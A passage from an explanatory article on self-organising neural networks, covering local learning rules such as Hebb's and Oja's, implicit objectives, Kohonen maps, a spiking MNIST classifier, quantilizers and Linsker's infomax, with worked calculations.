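# Self-organised neural networks without hand-specified objectives: what guides their learning and whether they can be trusted

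## What a self-organising network is and what a figure of merit does

A self-organising neural network is an artificial neural network whose structure arises from many local adjustments, without a central signal that specifies the task. The idea comes largely from neuroscience, where researchers wanted to know how a brain could wire itself when no part of it oversees the whole. Engineers have adopted it because such networks could learn without labelled data and, on suitable hardware, use less energy. Something still steers the process, despite what the name can suggest. In any network that learns, some changes last and others do not, and researchers usually try to capture the difference in a number. A figure of merit is any number used to rate the state or behaviour of a network as better or worse.

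In *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011) trained SAILnet, a simulated network of 1,536 neurons, on unlabelled patches of natural photographs, each 16 pixels square. The connections from pixels to neurons began as random noise. By the end of training, many neurons responded to an edge at one position and angle, and others to small blobs. Recordings from the primary visual cortex of macaque monkeys show the same mix of shapes, which the researchers hoped to explain. They had not specified that neurons should detect edges, which raises the question of what made an edge detector better than random noise.

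### Neurons, weights and local rules

An artificial neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function:

y = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and y is the neuron's output, or activity. A layer is a set of neurons that receive the same inputs, and a deep network stacks layers so that the outputs of one become the inputs of the next. SAILnet has a single layer, and its neurons emit discrete spikes when their accumulated input crosses a threshold, but the weights have the same role. Drawn as a picture, with a grey level for each pixel, the weights of a SAILnet neuron that detects edges look like a light band beside a dark one.

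A network learns by changing its weights, and a local learning rule changes each weight using only signals available at that connection or neuron. *Architecture Generalization with MetaNCA* (2026) gives the general form as Δwᵢⱼ = f(aᵢ, aⱼ, wᵢⱼ), where the change in the weight between neurons i and j depends on their two activities and the weight's present value. The simplest case is Hebb's rule, which strengthens the connection between neurons that are active together. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) writes it as Δwᵢⱼ ∝ xᵢxⱼ. By itself, this rule makes weights grow without limit, so most working versions add a decay term. SAILnet uses Erkki Oja's version, in which a weight w from input x to output y changes in proportion to y(x − yw).

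Two further rules keep SAILnet's neurons from all learning the same thing. When two neurons fire together more often than they would by chance, the inhibitory connection between them strengthens. A neuron's threshold rises when the neuron fires more often than a preset rate and falls when it fires less often. Both rules also use only information available at the neuron or connection being changed.

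Self-organisation results when such rules run for a long time. *A Theory of Natural Intelligence* (von der Malsburg, Stadelmann and Grewe, 2022) describes it as a loop in which connections shape activity and activity alters the connections, until the network reaches a stationary state. Its model case is the growth of nerve fibres from the eye to the brain in vertebrates. The fibres arrive in more or less random order and then rearrange into a smooth map of the retina.

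Most deep learning today works differently. In the textbook case, people supply inputs paired with correct answers, and a loss function measures how far the network's output is from the correct answer. Backpropagation then works backwards from the output, layer by layer, to calculate how much each weight contributed to the loss, and every weight moves slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The information needed to calculate a connection's error signal isn't all available at that connection, because, as *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026) points out, the signal depends on activities and weights in all the layers downstream of it.

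The contrast combines the use of labels with the locality of the learning rule, but these can vary separately. Backpropagation can also train on unlabelled images, as in many self-supervised systems, where the loss compares altered copies of the same picture. Local rules can also use labels. In *What Should a Neuron Aim For?* (Schneider, Neuhaus and colleagues, 2024), each hidden neuron receives the correct label as an extra input during training and adjusts itself according to its own objective.

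Researchers also disagree on what counts as "local". Fatan Serj, Parraga and Otazu (2026), in *Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy*, distinguish among updates that depend only on the two neurons at a connection, computations that pool activity across a layer, and computations that pool signals across a whole module. Their system uses all three, but they call it local because no error signal crosses between layers. *NeuroTrain* (2026), a survey of rules for spiking networks, includes chemical traces and modulatory influences among the signals available at a biological synapse. Because usage varies, it helps to check which signals a "local" rule uses.

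### Three roles for one number

Fifteen years before SAILnet, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, had already obtained edge detectors from photographs, and in their case the reason was on paper from the start. They wrote down a cost to minimise:

E = (error in rebuilding the image) + λ × (penalty for spreading activity over many units)

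The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty. For each patch, the algorithm first finds the activities that minimise E. It then adjusts the features slightly in the direction that reduces E, averaged over many patches. The pair trained 192 features on patches from ten photographs of the American northwest, and after about 400,000 presentations the features had settled into localised, oriented edges at several scales. Edges lower E because a few of them can rebuild a patch of a natural scene that would take many less suitable features. Principal components, which are chosen instead to capture the most variance in the images, spread across the whole patch and resemble almost nothing in the visual cortex.

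The cost E is a **training objective**, a figure of merit that the network's own updates increase or decrease. Here, people chose E and derived the learning rule from it using calculus.

SAILnet's designers went the other way. They adapted rules that the neuroscientist Peter Földiák had published in 1990, and none of those rules contains the error in rebuilding the image. Zylberberg and colleagues then showed that the rules reduce that error anyway. Their argument starts from the update that direct minimisation of the error would require. For neuron i, with activity nᵢ and weight wᵢ from a pixel of brightness x, the change is proportional to

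nᵢ(x − n₁w₁ − n₂w₂ − …)

with one term for every neuron in the network. That rule isn't local, since the connection would need to know what all the other neurons are doing. But SAILnet's neurons fire rarely and almost independently of one another, so over several images the other neurons' terms are small, and because some of their weights are positive and others negative they largely cancel. What remains is nᵢ(x − nᵢwᵢ), which is Oja's rule. The reconstruction error is therefore an **implicit objective**: a quantity that an analyst finds the rule to improve, whether or not anyone wrote the rule with it in mind. In SAILnet the result is approximate, and it depends on the other two rules keeping activity sparse and uncorrelated.

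In the 1980s, Ralph Linsker of IBM had asked the same sort of question about simulated layers trained with a Hebb-type rule. The layers had developed cells that responded to contrast and to the orientation of edges, and he wanted to know whether the rule was optimising anything. Linsker's *Towards an Organizing Principle for a Layered Perceptual Network* reports that, for a simple linear cell, a suitable rule maximises the variance of the cell's output, subject to certain constraints. From there he proposed infomax, the principle that each layer should pass on as much information about its input as its constraints allow. He also observed that an algorithm by Teuvo Kohonen, which is not expressed in terms of information or optimisation, roughly satisfies infomax's conditions in some simple cases. He wrote that a principle of this kind may explain what an algorithm is "for".

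Many different principles can fit the same result. In *Nonlinear Hebbian Learning as a Unifying Principle in Receptive Field Formation*, Brito and Gerstner (2016) examined rules of the form Δw ∝ x f(u), where x is a neuron's inputs, u is their weighted sum and f is some curve. Each such rule performs gradient ascent on the average of another function F, whose slope is f, so each choice of f has its own implicit objective. They tried ten curves on natural images, and seven produced localised edge detectors. Reversing the sign of those seven produced random-looking weight patterns. In *Edges are the 'Independent Components' of Natural Scenes*, Bell and Sejnowski also obtained edges by applying a nonlinear form of infomax to photographs.

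The answer to the opening question is therefore less specific than the 1996 cost suggests. An edge-shaped filter passed over natural scenes gives a response near zero most of the time and a very large one now and then. A large family of figures of merit rewards that pattern, so an edge-shaped filter improves the score under any of them. The result also depends heavily on the photographs and how they are prepared. Researchers usually filter them first to even out the variance between coarse and fine detail. When Brito and Gerstner did this only partially, small networks learned broad, unlocalised patterns instead. Edge detectors in a trained network are therefore not enough to identify the objective that produced them.

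People also judge the finished network by an outside measure, the **designer's test**. For SAILnet, the researchers fitted the same mathematical shape to 299 model neurons and 116 recorded monkey cells, and checked that the model covered the range found in the animals. They used this comparison to decide whether the rules were worth publishing, but not to change any of the network's weights.

A designer's test can influence a system more than this. Fatan Serj and colleagues trained a four-layer vision system with local rules and no labels, then attached a simple classifier to measure what it had learned. It scored 80.1% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, 5.7 percentage points below a network of the same size trained by backpropagation. They report that they did use labels to choose the batch size, rule configuration and number of memory slots, by picking settings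 that scored well on a validation set. The system also had hand-designed filters at the front, and with no learning at all it reached 61.4%, against 10% for guessing. Learning added almost 19 points, so most of the system's advantage over chance was there before training. Although the local rules used no labels, people had aimed the system at object recognition through their choice of settings and their design of the filters.

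"No hand-specified objective" may therefore mean that a network lacks any one of these three things while still having the others. SAILnet had no written training objective, but it had an implicit one and a test. *A Hebbian/Anti-Hebbian Network for Online Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Hu, Pehlevan and Chklovskii, 2015) derives purely local rules from an explicit cost, so a local rule is not evidence that an objective is missing. *Self-Motivated Growing Neural Network for Adaptive Architecture via Local Structural Plasticity* (2025) introduces a network that adds and removes connections according to local statistics, but ordinary gradient training sets its weights, so "self-motivated" describes only the growth of its structure.

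Sometimes designers use the task objective to choose a network's local learning rules rather than to train the network directly. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (Perin, Anselmi and Deny, 2026) gives each layer a small loss built from quantities in its own neighbourhood. An outer loop trains the network with these local losses, measures the result against a global loss that the designers chose, and adjusts the local losses to improve that result. On a reduced digit-recognition task, the discovered rules reached 67% accuracy on digits that the outer loop had never used, against 71% for backpropagation. Each layer follows only a local formula, but the task still guides its updates because the outer loop selected that formula for the task.

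### Entropy and mutual information

Several figures of merit proposed for self-organising networks are amounts of information. They include infomax and empowerment, which scores an agent by how much its actions can shape what it later observes. These measures are based on two definitions from Claude Shannon's information theory.

The entropy of a variable X measures how uncertain its value is before anyone looks:

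H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over all values x, and p(x) is the probability of each. The unit is the bit when the logarithms are to base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0 bits.

Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells us, on average, about another:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ] = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

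Here p(x,y) is the probability that x and y occur together, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains about Y once X is known. For a neuron with inputs X and output Y, Schneider and colleagues interpret the same equation as dividing the output's entropy into information about the inputs and the neuron's own randomness.

Take a signal that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, sent through a channel that flips it 10% of the time. The output is also 0 or 1 with equal probability, so H(Y) = 1 bit. Someone who knows the input still faces a 10% chance of a flip, and that leaves

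H(Y|X) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.33 + 0.14 = 0.47 bits

The channel therefore carries about 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits per signal. With one error in ten, it loses almost half the information, because the receiver cannot identify which signals are wrong.

At a flip rate of 50%, the output still has a full bit of entropy but carries no information about the input, so a varied output may be pure noise. At 100%, every output is wrong, but it carries a full bit of information about the input because anyone who knows about the flipping can undo it. Mutual information measures how well the input can be recovered from the output, not whether the output is correct, useful or in a form that the next layer can read.

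Neither high nor low entropy is good in itself. Olshausen and Field wanted each unit's activity to have low entropy, provided that the units together still described the image, and in their trained network the entropy per unit fell from 4.6 bits to 4.0. But Linsker's infomax favours high entropy in a layer's output as a whole, as long as little of it is noise.

### Three meanings of trust

Trusting a network can mean expecting it to settle into predictable behaviour. Von der Malsburg and colleagues include settling in their definition of self-organisation, but a local rule doesn't guarantee it. Perin and colleagues found that some candidate rules quickly drove the weights towards enormous values or towards zero, and they had to halt those runs automatically. Even SAILnet's weights keep fluctuating around their final values after they stop drifting on average. How much they fluctuate depends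 on the size of each update step, and they stay fixed only if learning is switched off.

It can also mean that people can check what the network has learned. Schneider and colleagues, who support local learning, argue that the role of an individual neuron often stays obscure in a network trained on one global loss, whereas a neuron's own stated goal describes what it is meant to do. The rules that Perin's group discovered are short formulas that a person can read term by term, but the result of applying a rule is harder to read than the rule itself. SAILnet's weights are easy to interpret because they connect directly to pixels and form pictures. The weights of a neuron several layers further in don't form such pictures.

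The most demanding meaning is that the network serves the ends people intend. A network can meet the other two and fail this one. Brito and Gerstner's sign-reversed rules are as simple as the originals, and an analyst can state exactly which quantity they increase, yet they produce features nobody wants. This failure matters little in an image model, because the designer's test catches it and the researcher tries another rule. It matters more in a system that acts in the world. There, the learned goal, which is the outcome the system's behaviour is actually directed towards, may differ from the training objective even when the system passes every test the designers thought to run.

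## Learning rules with no written objective

SAILnet's rules reduce an error that appears in none of them. Not every local rule has a hidden objective like this. When a rule has one, it shows what the network is learning to do, and for the simplest rules a few lines of algebra are enough to derive it. The rule for Kohonen's self-organising map, one of the best-known networks of this kind, has no single objective.

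### Why Hebb's rule runs away

Take a neuron whose output y is simply the weighted sum of its inputs, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …. Hebb's rule changes each weight by

Δwᵢ = γ y xᵢ

where γ is a small positive step size. Lecture slides from MIT give a short proof that the weights never settle. The squared length of the list of weights, |w|² = w₁² + w₂² + …, changes at the rate 2γy². A square is never negative, so the length grows whenever the neuron responds and never shrinks. Larger weights then give a larger output, and a larger output gives larger changes.

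The rule does have an implicit objective. Suppose the inputs average zero, and let C be their covariance matrix, the table that holds each input's variance and, for each pair, how far they vary together. Averaged over many inputs, Hebb's rule changes the weights by γCw. That is γ times the gradient of ½wᵀCw, and wᵀCw is the variance of the neuron's output. For two inputs it comes to

w₁² var(x₁) + 2w₁w₂ cov(x₁,x₂) + w₂² var(x₂)

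Hebb's rule is therefore gradient ascent on half the output variance, but this quantity has no maximum because doubling every weight quadruples it.

### How Oja's rule stops the growth

Oja (1982), in *A Simplified Neuron Model as a Principal Component Analyzer*, began with a neuron that takes a Hebbian step and then divides all its weights by their overall length, so that |w| stays at 1. Real synapses might do something similar, he suggested, because they compete for limited resources such as receptor molecules. The division needs a sum over every weight, so it isn't local. But when the step is small, the whole procedure is almost the same as the rule that SAILnet later adopted,

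Δwᵢ = γ y (xᵢ − y wᵢ)

and the connection has everything this formula requires. The new term shrinks each weight, and shrinks it more when the output is large. Under this rule |w|² changes at the rate 2γy²(1 − |w|²), which is positive when the length is below 1 and negative when it is above. The length drifts to 1 without anyone dividing by it.

Averaged over inputs, the change is

γ [Cw − (wᵀCw)w]

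The first term of Oja's rule is the gradient of half the output variance, as in Hebb's rule. When the weights have length 1, the second term removes the part of that gradient that would lengthen them. The remaining update increases the variance as steeply as possible while keeping the length at 1. Oja's rule therefore has an implicit objective, the output variance when the weights have length 1, and this objective has a maximum.

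Suppose two inputs each have variance 2 and their covariance is 1. The weights start at w = (1, 0), and the step size is 0.1. Then Cw = (2, 1) and the output variance is 2. Subtracting 2 × (1, 0) from Cw leaves (0, 1), so the first step moves w to (1, 0.1). The table continues the calculation and shows Hebb's rule alongside.

| Step | Oja weights | Output variance | Hebb weights | Output variance |
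|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, 0.00 | 2.00 | 1.00, 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.00, 0.10 | 2.22 | 1.20, 0.10 | 3.14 |
| 2 | 0.99, 0.20 | 2.42 | 1.45, 0.24 | 5.02 |
| 3 | 0.97, 0.29 | 2.59 | 1.76, 0.43 | 8.13 |
| 4 | 0.94, 0.37 | 2.72 | 2.16, 0.70 | 13.31 |
| 5 | 0.91, 0.44 | 2.81 | 2.66, 1.05 | 21.98 |

Under Oja's rule, the weights approach (0.71, 0.71), where the output variance is 3, the maximum for weights of length 1. Each weight reaches about 249,000 after fifty steps of Hebb's rule.

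The direction of greatest variance is the first principal component of the data. Oja showed that the averaged rule, run in continuous time, converges to this direction from almost any starting point, provided that one direction has more variance than all the others. If the inputs consist of one fixed pattern plus equal noise on every line, the weights converge to the pattern, and the neuron becomes a good detector of it even though nobody specified the pattern in advance. Variance is a crude guide to what matters, though, and a neuron that receives video of a room with a flickering lamp may well learn the flicker.

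A self-limiting Hebbian rule can also come from a quite different objective. Echeveste and Gros, in *An objective function for self-limiting neural plasticity rules*, started from Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a probability distribution is to a change in some parameter. Their parameter tracks the overall growth of the weights, and they minimise the sensitivity, so that learning stops once small changes in the weights no longer alter the distribution of outputs. For a neuron with summed input x and an S-shaped output y between 0 and 1, the quantity to minimise is the average of

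(N + x(1 − 2y))²

where N is a constant. With N = 2 and no bias, it reaches zero at x ≈ 2.4 and x ≈ −2.4, where the output is about 0.92 or 0.08. Gradient descent then gives a rule with a Hebbian factor and a second factor, N + x(1 − 2y), which turns negative once x is further from zero than those two points. Strengthening becomes weakening, and the weights stay finite.

Echeveste and Gros gave such a neuron 100 inputs, one of which varied twice as widely as the rest, and it found the principal component, as Oja's neuron would. They also trained it on images of overlapping bars, and it came to respond to a single bar even when every training image contained two. The averaged form of Oja's rule depends only on variances and covariances, whereas this rule is also sensitive to finer features of the input distribution. The first experiment alone couldn't distinguish between the two rules' objectives.

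### Testing a rule for a hidden objective

There is a general test. Write Vᵢ for the average change that a rule makes to weight i. If V is the gradient of some function E, then Vᵢ is the slope of E along weight i, and differentiating again along weight j gives the same answer in either order:

∂Vᵢ/∂wⱼ = ∂Vⱼ/∂wᵢ

The matrix of derivatives must be symmetric, meaning that a small change in weight j alters the push on weight i exactly as much as the same change in weight i alters the push on weight j. For a smooth rule whose weights can take any values, symmetry everywhere also guarantees that a suitable E exists.

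Hebb's rule passes the test because its matrix is C, and the covariance of x₁ with x₂ is the same as that of x₂ with x₁. All the rules in the family that Brito and Gerstner examined pass for a similar reason, so each has its own implicit objective. A rule with V = (−w₂, w₁) fails because the two derivatives are −1 and 1. This rule moves the weights in a circle, so it can't be steadily increasing an objective, which would have to return to its starting value when the weights did.

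Oja's rule also fails the test. In the example above, at w = (1, 0), the push on the first weight changes by −1 per unit of the second weight, while the push on the second changes by +1 per unit of the first. Yet the rule increases the variance on the unit sphere. The test covers every direction in which the weights could move, including the changes in length that Oja's extra term corrects. Passing it therefore proves that an objective exists, but a rule that fails is only shown not to follow an ordinary gradient, and may still steadily improve some quantity under a constraint.

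Some learning rules do not consistently increase any function of the weights. Leen studied networks that extend Oja's neuron with connections among several neurons, and found settings at which the weights can either settle on the principal components or enter a limit cycle, a loop that they repeat forever. No function of the weights can keep rising around such a loop, because it must return to its starting value when the weights do.

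### Kohonen's map

Teuvo Kohonen published the self-organising map in 1982. Its neurons sit at fixed places on a chain or a grid, and each has a list of weights that marks a point in the space of the data. At every step the algorithm picks a data point v at random and finds the winner, the neuron r whose weights lie closest to v. Every neuron s then moves towards v:

Δwₛ = ε h(r,s)(v − wₛ)

Here ε is the step size, and the neighbourhood function h(r,s) is 1 for the winner and falls with distance along the grid. Neighbours on the grid move together, so they end up responding to similar data, and the grid becomes a map for viewing data with many dimensions.

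Suppose three neurons in a chain have weights 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and h is 1 for the winner, 0.5 one place away and 0.1 two places away. When a data point arrives at 0.4, the second neuron wins because its weight is closest. With a step size of 0.1, the rule moves the three weights to 0.115, 0.22 and 0.875.

The same three neurons fail the symmetry test. If the data spread evenly between 0 and 1, and leaving out the step size, the average push on the first neuron changes by 0.09 per unit change in the third weight, while the push on the third neuron changes by 0.15 per unit change in the first weight. The discrepancy comes from the borders between the neurons' territories. Moving the third weight also moves the border between the second and third territories. Data points near that border get a new winner, and the strength of their pull on the first neuron drops abruptly from 0.5 to 0.1.

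Erwin, Obermayer and Schulten (1992), in *Self-organizing maps*, proved that, for a chain of neurons and evenly spread data, Kohonen's rule doesn't follow the gradient of any energy function. This holds even if the gradient can be multiplied by a factor common to all the neurons, which may vary with the state of the network. The rule fails this looser test at the weights 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, for example. The best description the three researchers could find gives each neuron its own energy function. Each neuron reduces its own energy on average, but its movement changes the energies of the others, and the network doesn't descend their sum.

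Even so, Erwin and colleagues proved in the same paper that a chain trained on one-dimensional data sorts itself into order with probability one, for any neighbourhood function that decreases with distance. From any starting state, some finite sequence of data points will sort the chain. Random draws eventually produce such a sequence, and once the chain is in order the rule cannot disturb it. So a network can reach a predictable end without improving any single number along the way. However, the time it takes depends heavily on the shape of the neighbourhood function, and some shapes keep the chain disordered for many steps. The researchers also doubted that anyone would find a strict proof for grids of two or more dimensions, because even a well-ordered map can lose its order. *Concerning the differentiability of the energy function in vector quantization algorithms* similarly reports that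 people see the map converge in practice but find convergence very hard to prove.

An objective does appear late in training. *Magnification Laws of Winner-Relaxing and Winner-Enhancing Kohonen Feature Maps* explains that a natural candidate for the energy function is valid for a finite set of data points as long as none of them crosses a border, a condition that typically holds in the last phase. Erwin's group likewise found that the finished map very nearly minimises a function proposed by Luttrell in 1989. That function is a poor guide to the earlier phase, when a disordered map becomes ordered, which is the phase most in need of explanation.

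Tom Heskes later found a small change that gives the map an energy function throughout. His version picks the winner by an average over the neighbourhood: the winning neuron k is the one with the lowest value of

Σⱼ h(k,j) |v − wⱼ|²

*A Rigorous Link Between Self-Organizing Maps and Gaussian Mixture Models* (2020) gives the energy as the average of this lowest value over all the data. In the three-neuron example, the data point at 0.4 now goes to the first neuron, with a score of 0.135, although the second is closer. The second scores 0.21 because its score also includes the third neuron, which is far away at 0.9. Heskes's choice of winner removes the problem at the borders, because two neurons have equal scores on the border between them and a data point that crosses it causes no jump in the energy.

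*Median topographic maps for biomedical data sets* (2009) notes that the two versions often pick the same winner in practice. Whether a map has an energy function can thus depend on a detail that makes little difference to the result. An energy function is useful because someone training the map can check that it is falling, but having one doesn't make the map a better description of the data.

### A network said to contain no functions

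In 2022 a programmer writing under the name D𝜋 posted the code of what he called a self-organised neural network. He wrote that it contained no functions, and challenged readers to add one and optimise something. Another pseudonymous writer, lsusr, restated the method in *D𝜋′s Spiking Network*, and several readers ran the code.

The network classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. D𝜋 used a version that shuffles the pixels of every image in the same way, so a method can't rely on neighbouring pixels being related. The network has ten groups of neurons, one for each digit, and each neuron connects to a handful of pixels. An image arrives in four passes. The first pass includes only the most intense pixels, and the last includes all pixels that aren't blank. Each active pixel adds its weight to a neuron's running total, and the neuron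 spikes and resets when the total reaches a threshold. The group with the most spikes gives the answer.

During training, the code adds a fixed amount to the active connections in the group for the correct digit, or subtracts a fixed amount from those in a wrong group. All weights decay slowly. Weak connections disappear, and new ones grow from active pixels. These rules were not enough for good accuracy, and D𝜋 wrote that the solution was to ask when the network should learn instead of how.

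His answer was to have the network learn only from the images on which it does worst. For the correct group, the difference score is the strongest wrong group's spike count minus the correct group's, and the code strengthens the correct group only when this score is in the top 5% of those seen so far. In a trained network, the correct group averaged 1,640 spikes per image and the strongest wrong group 734, so a typical score is well below zero and the top 5% comes from images the network got wrong or only narrowly got right. For each wrong group, the score is its spike count minus the average count of the other groups, and the code weakens the group only when that score is in the top 0.66%.

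Storing and sorting millions of scores would be slow, so D𝜋 used a running estimate. The code keeps a mark. Whenever a score is above the mark, the mark moves up 19 steps, and whenever a score is below it, the mark moves down 1. If p is the share of scores above the mark, the movements balance when

19p = 1 − p

which gives p = 1/20, or 5%. Suppose scores spread evenly between 0 and 100. With the mark at 50, the average movement is 0.5 × 19 − 0.5 × 1, or 9 steps up. At 90 it is 1 step up, at 95 it is zero, and at 99 it is 0.8 of a step down. For the top 0.66%, the upward move has to be about 150 steps.

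This estimator has an objective in the strict sense, although D𝜋 did not write it down. On average, its updates follow gradient descent on the mean of the quantile loss, a penalty of 19 for every unit by which a score exceeds the mark and 1 for every unit by which it falls short. The estimator adjusts only one number, so there are no pairs of derivatives to compare and it passes the symmetry test automatically.

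### How well it worked

D𝜋 reported 98.9% accuracy on the shuffled test digits with about 750,000 connections, and more than 98.6% with about 80,000. One reader who ran the smaller network for almost 11 million steps saw it level off near 98.5%. D𝜋 replied that the fixed weight change was too large for a network of that size, halved it, and reported that accuracy then stayed above 98.6%. The network never stops learning, so each figure describes its accuracy at one point in a run.

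The result is real but was well short of the best. Ladder networks, which combine backpropagation with a denoising task, had reached 99.43% on the same problem in 2015, or 57 errors on 10,000 test digits against D𝜋's 110. D𝜋 thought the fair comparison was backpropagation without regularisation, the extra constraints that discourage a network from memorising its training data. He put that at 98.75%, which leaves his network slightly ahead, and his network uses only additions. But MNIST is an easy test, and readers pointed out that almost every method does well on it.

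They suggested Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures in the same format. lsusr's first run, with the original settings, did poorly. D𝜋 said this was partly because the shades of the new images were reversed. He then changed the two selection thresholds several times, until the network reached 90.2% with 792 neurons per group and 90.5% with ten times as many. A reader had cited 88.33% for an ordinary fully connected network, so this is a respectable score for a method that ignores the layout of the pixels. Networks that use the layout scored above 96%. D𝜋 said the method gave bad results on CIFAR, a set of small colour photographs, and needed additions.

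### Where the objectives are

The most obvious one is in the labels. Each image comes with its correct digit, which determines the groups that the code may strengthen or weaken. This is supervised learning by the usual definition, and the network's ten groups encode the task before training starts. The weight changes are mostly local, but each group's updates also depend on the label and a comparison with the other groups' spike counts.

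The difference score also guides learning. It is a figure of merit for each image, under which the correct group should beat every other group. If the moving 5% mark were fixed at zero, the procedure would closely resemble the perceptron rule of the 1950s, which corrects the weights only after a wrong answer. For simple weighted sums, that rule follows the gradient of the amount by which the wrong answer wins. It is an open question whether the complete system, with its moving marks, decay and changing connections, follows the gradient of anything, but either way the labels and the score set the direction of learning.

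D𝜋 judged the network by its accuracy, and he also used accuracy to choose its settings. He described trying thousands of variations, and he adjusted the network for Fashion-MNIST to raise its score. His written description mentioned only in passing one important setting, the minimum that a neuron's running total must already exceed for the neuron to learn. A reader found this minimum in the code and reported in *D𝜋′s Spiking Network* that the network never became very accurate without it. D𝜋 agreed that it mattered and said he had found the best value by scanning a range.

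### Quantilizers and the borrowed safety argument

D𝜋 called his estimator a "quantiliser". When he searched for the word, he found a paper by Jessica Taylor with almost the same term in its title. He took the paper as mathematical support for his method and hoped he had shown that a safer kind of AI was effective.

Taylor addressed a different problem. An agent that picks whichever action scores highest on a utility function, which rates how good each outcome is, may do something terrible if the function leaves out something people care about. *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Taylor worked, gives the example of a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market but doesn't include avoiding a crash. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those people would take, weighted by how likely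 they are. It ranks these by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q.

Picking from the top fraction q multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q. This guarantees that, for any measure of hidden harm that is never negative, the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. If human traders would take a market-crashing action once in 10,000 decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes it at most once in 1,000, while a maximiser might take it every time.

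*When to use quantilization* shows that the guarantee depends on hidden effects being only losses. If hidden effects can be unlimited gains as well as unlimited losses, the only strategy with any guarantee is to imitate the trusted distribution exactly. According to MIRI, Taylor also showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

D𝜋's network picks training images from a top fraction of them. When the trained network gives an answer, it chooses whichever of ten groups has the most spikes, without using a trusted distribution of answers or a random choice. When a reader remarked that his algorithm was different from Taylor's, D𝜋 agreed and said that he was citing her paper as a vindication of the concept.

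One could try to apply the theorem to training instead, with "learn from this image" as the action and the training set as the trusted distribution. The expected harm from one choice would then be at most 20 times that from learning from a random image. D𝜋 argued that Taylor's conditions hold because each update is small. Small updates would help if their harms added up, because the factor of 20 would then apply to the total. But the network's behaviour depends on all its updates together, and when harm depends on a combination of choices, the factors multiply. The bound is then 400 times for two choices, and too large to be useful for millions.

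Even for one choice, a factor of 20 can be large. Suppose that 0.5% of the training images are labelled incorrectly. If a network has otherwise learned the digits, its outputs will differ most from the incorrect labels, so those images will get some of the highest difference scores. If they are all in the top 5%, they make up 10% of the images that the correct-digit rule uses for learning. That is 20 times their share of the data, the most the bound allows.

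## Maximising the information that a layer passes on

Oja and Kohonen began with learning rules, and analysts later asked what those rules improved. Linsker's infomax instead starts with what a layer should maximise and leaves open how the connections should change to do so.

Linsker stated the principle for a layer of cells, L, that sends signals to another layer, M. The score applies to layer M as a whole, whereas some later schemes give each neuron its own goal.

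### Equal regions and short borders

The mutual information between the two layers, which Linsker calls the information rate, is

R = H(M) − H(M|L)

H(M) is the entropy of the output, and H(M|L) is the part of it that is due to noise.

Linsker worked out what this implies in a simple two-dimensional model. Each input is a point on a flat surface of area A. Noise shifts the point by at most a small distance ν, and the network then assigns the shifted point to one of a fixed number of output states. The states therefore divide the surface into regions.

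If inputs are equally likely everywhere, the probability p(M) of an output state is its region's share of the area. The output entropy is then highest when all the regions have equal areas. The noise entropy depends on the borders. A point further than ν from every border always produces the same output, so it adds nothing. Only points in a thin strip along the borders can go either way, and the area of that strip is roughly proportional to ν times the border length. Putting the two together gives

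R ≈ −Σ p(M) log p(M) − (γν/A) Σ s(M)

where s(M) is the length of border that region M shares with other regions and γ is a positive constant that depends on the type of noise. When ν is small, the output entropy matters most, so the best layouts have equal areas. Among those, the layout with the shortest borders wins.

A square with sides of length 1 can be divided among four output states as four quadrants or four equal parallel strips. Both layouts give an output entropy of 2 bits, but the borders inside the square have a total length of 2 for the quadrants and 3 for the strips, so the strips lose 1.5 times as much information to noise. A layout with one region covering 70% of the square and three covering 10% each has an output entropy of only 1.36 bits, and when there is little noise, shorter borders cannot make up the difference.

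When some inputs are more common than others, the same argument holds with areas and borders weighted by probability. The regions should then be equally probable instead of equally large, so common inputs get more output states. Linsker (1990), in *Perceptual Neural Organization*, reports that later work showed Kohonen's map does not have this property, although people first thought it did.

### How maps and orientation detectors follow

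To get a map, Linsker added connections within layer M that sometimes change the chosen output state into a neighbouring one, which makes neighbouring states easy to confuse. Noise also makes inputs on either side of a border between regions easy to confuse. The layer loses the least information when these confusions coincide, which happens when adjacent regions of the input surface belong to neighbouring output states. The result is a topographic map, ordered like Kohonen's.

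The noise model also determines what the map represents. In one example, the inputs are fuzzy discs of activity. The position of a disc's centre varies far more than the noise does, while the details of its outline vary about as much as the noise. A layer that maximises information therefore represents position and ignores outline, so the noise model has the same effect as labelling position as important.

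Linsker used a similar argument to derive orientation detectors. Suppose the inputs are bars that differ in horizontal position and angle. A bar at 0° is the same as a bar at 180°, so the space of inputs is like the surface of a cylinder, with position running along it and angle around it. The output layer is a single row of cells, which forms a line on this surface. Linsker assumed that the line was a helix with evenly spaced cells, and asked how steeply it should wind.

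Borders are shortest when each neighbourhood of cells covers a roughly square patch of the surface. If the connections within layer M blur activity over large neighbourhoods, a straight line along the cylinder produces such patches, and the cells' responses depend on position but not angle. If the neighbourhoods are smaller, a straight line would give each one a long, narrow patch, so the line has to wind. Each cell then responds to a bar at a particular position and angle, and the preferred angle changes steadily along the row and repeats. Cells in the visual cortex have a similar arrangement, known as orientation columns.

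The helix had equal regions and map order built in, so infomax determined only its pitch. But when Linsker ran Kohonen's algorithm on the same problem with 50 cells and no helix, it produced a very similar line, apart from one reversal of direction.

### Two neurons with one decision

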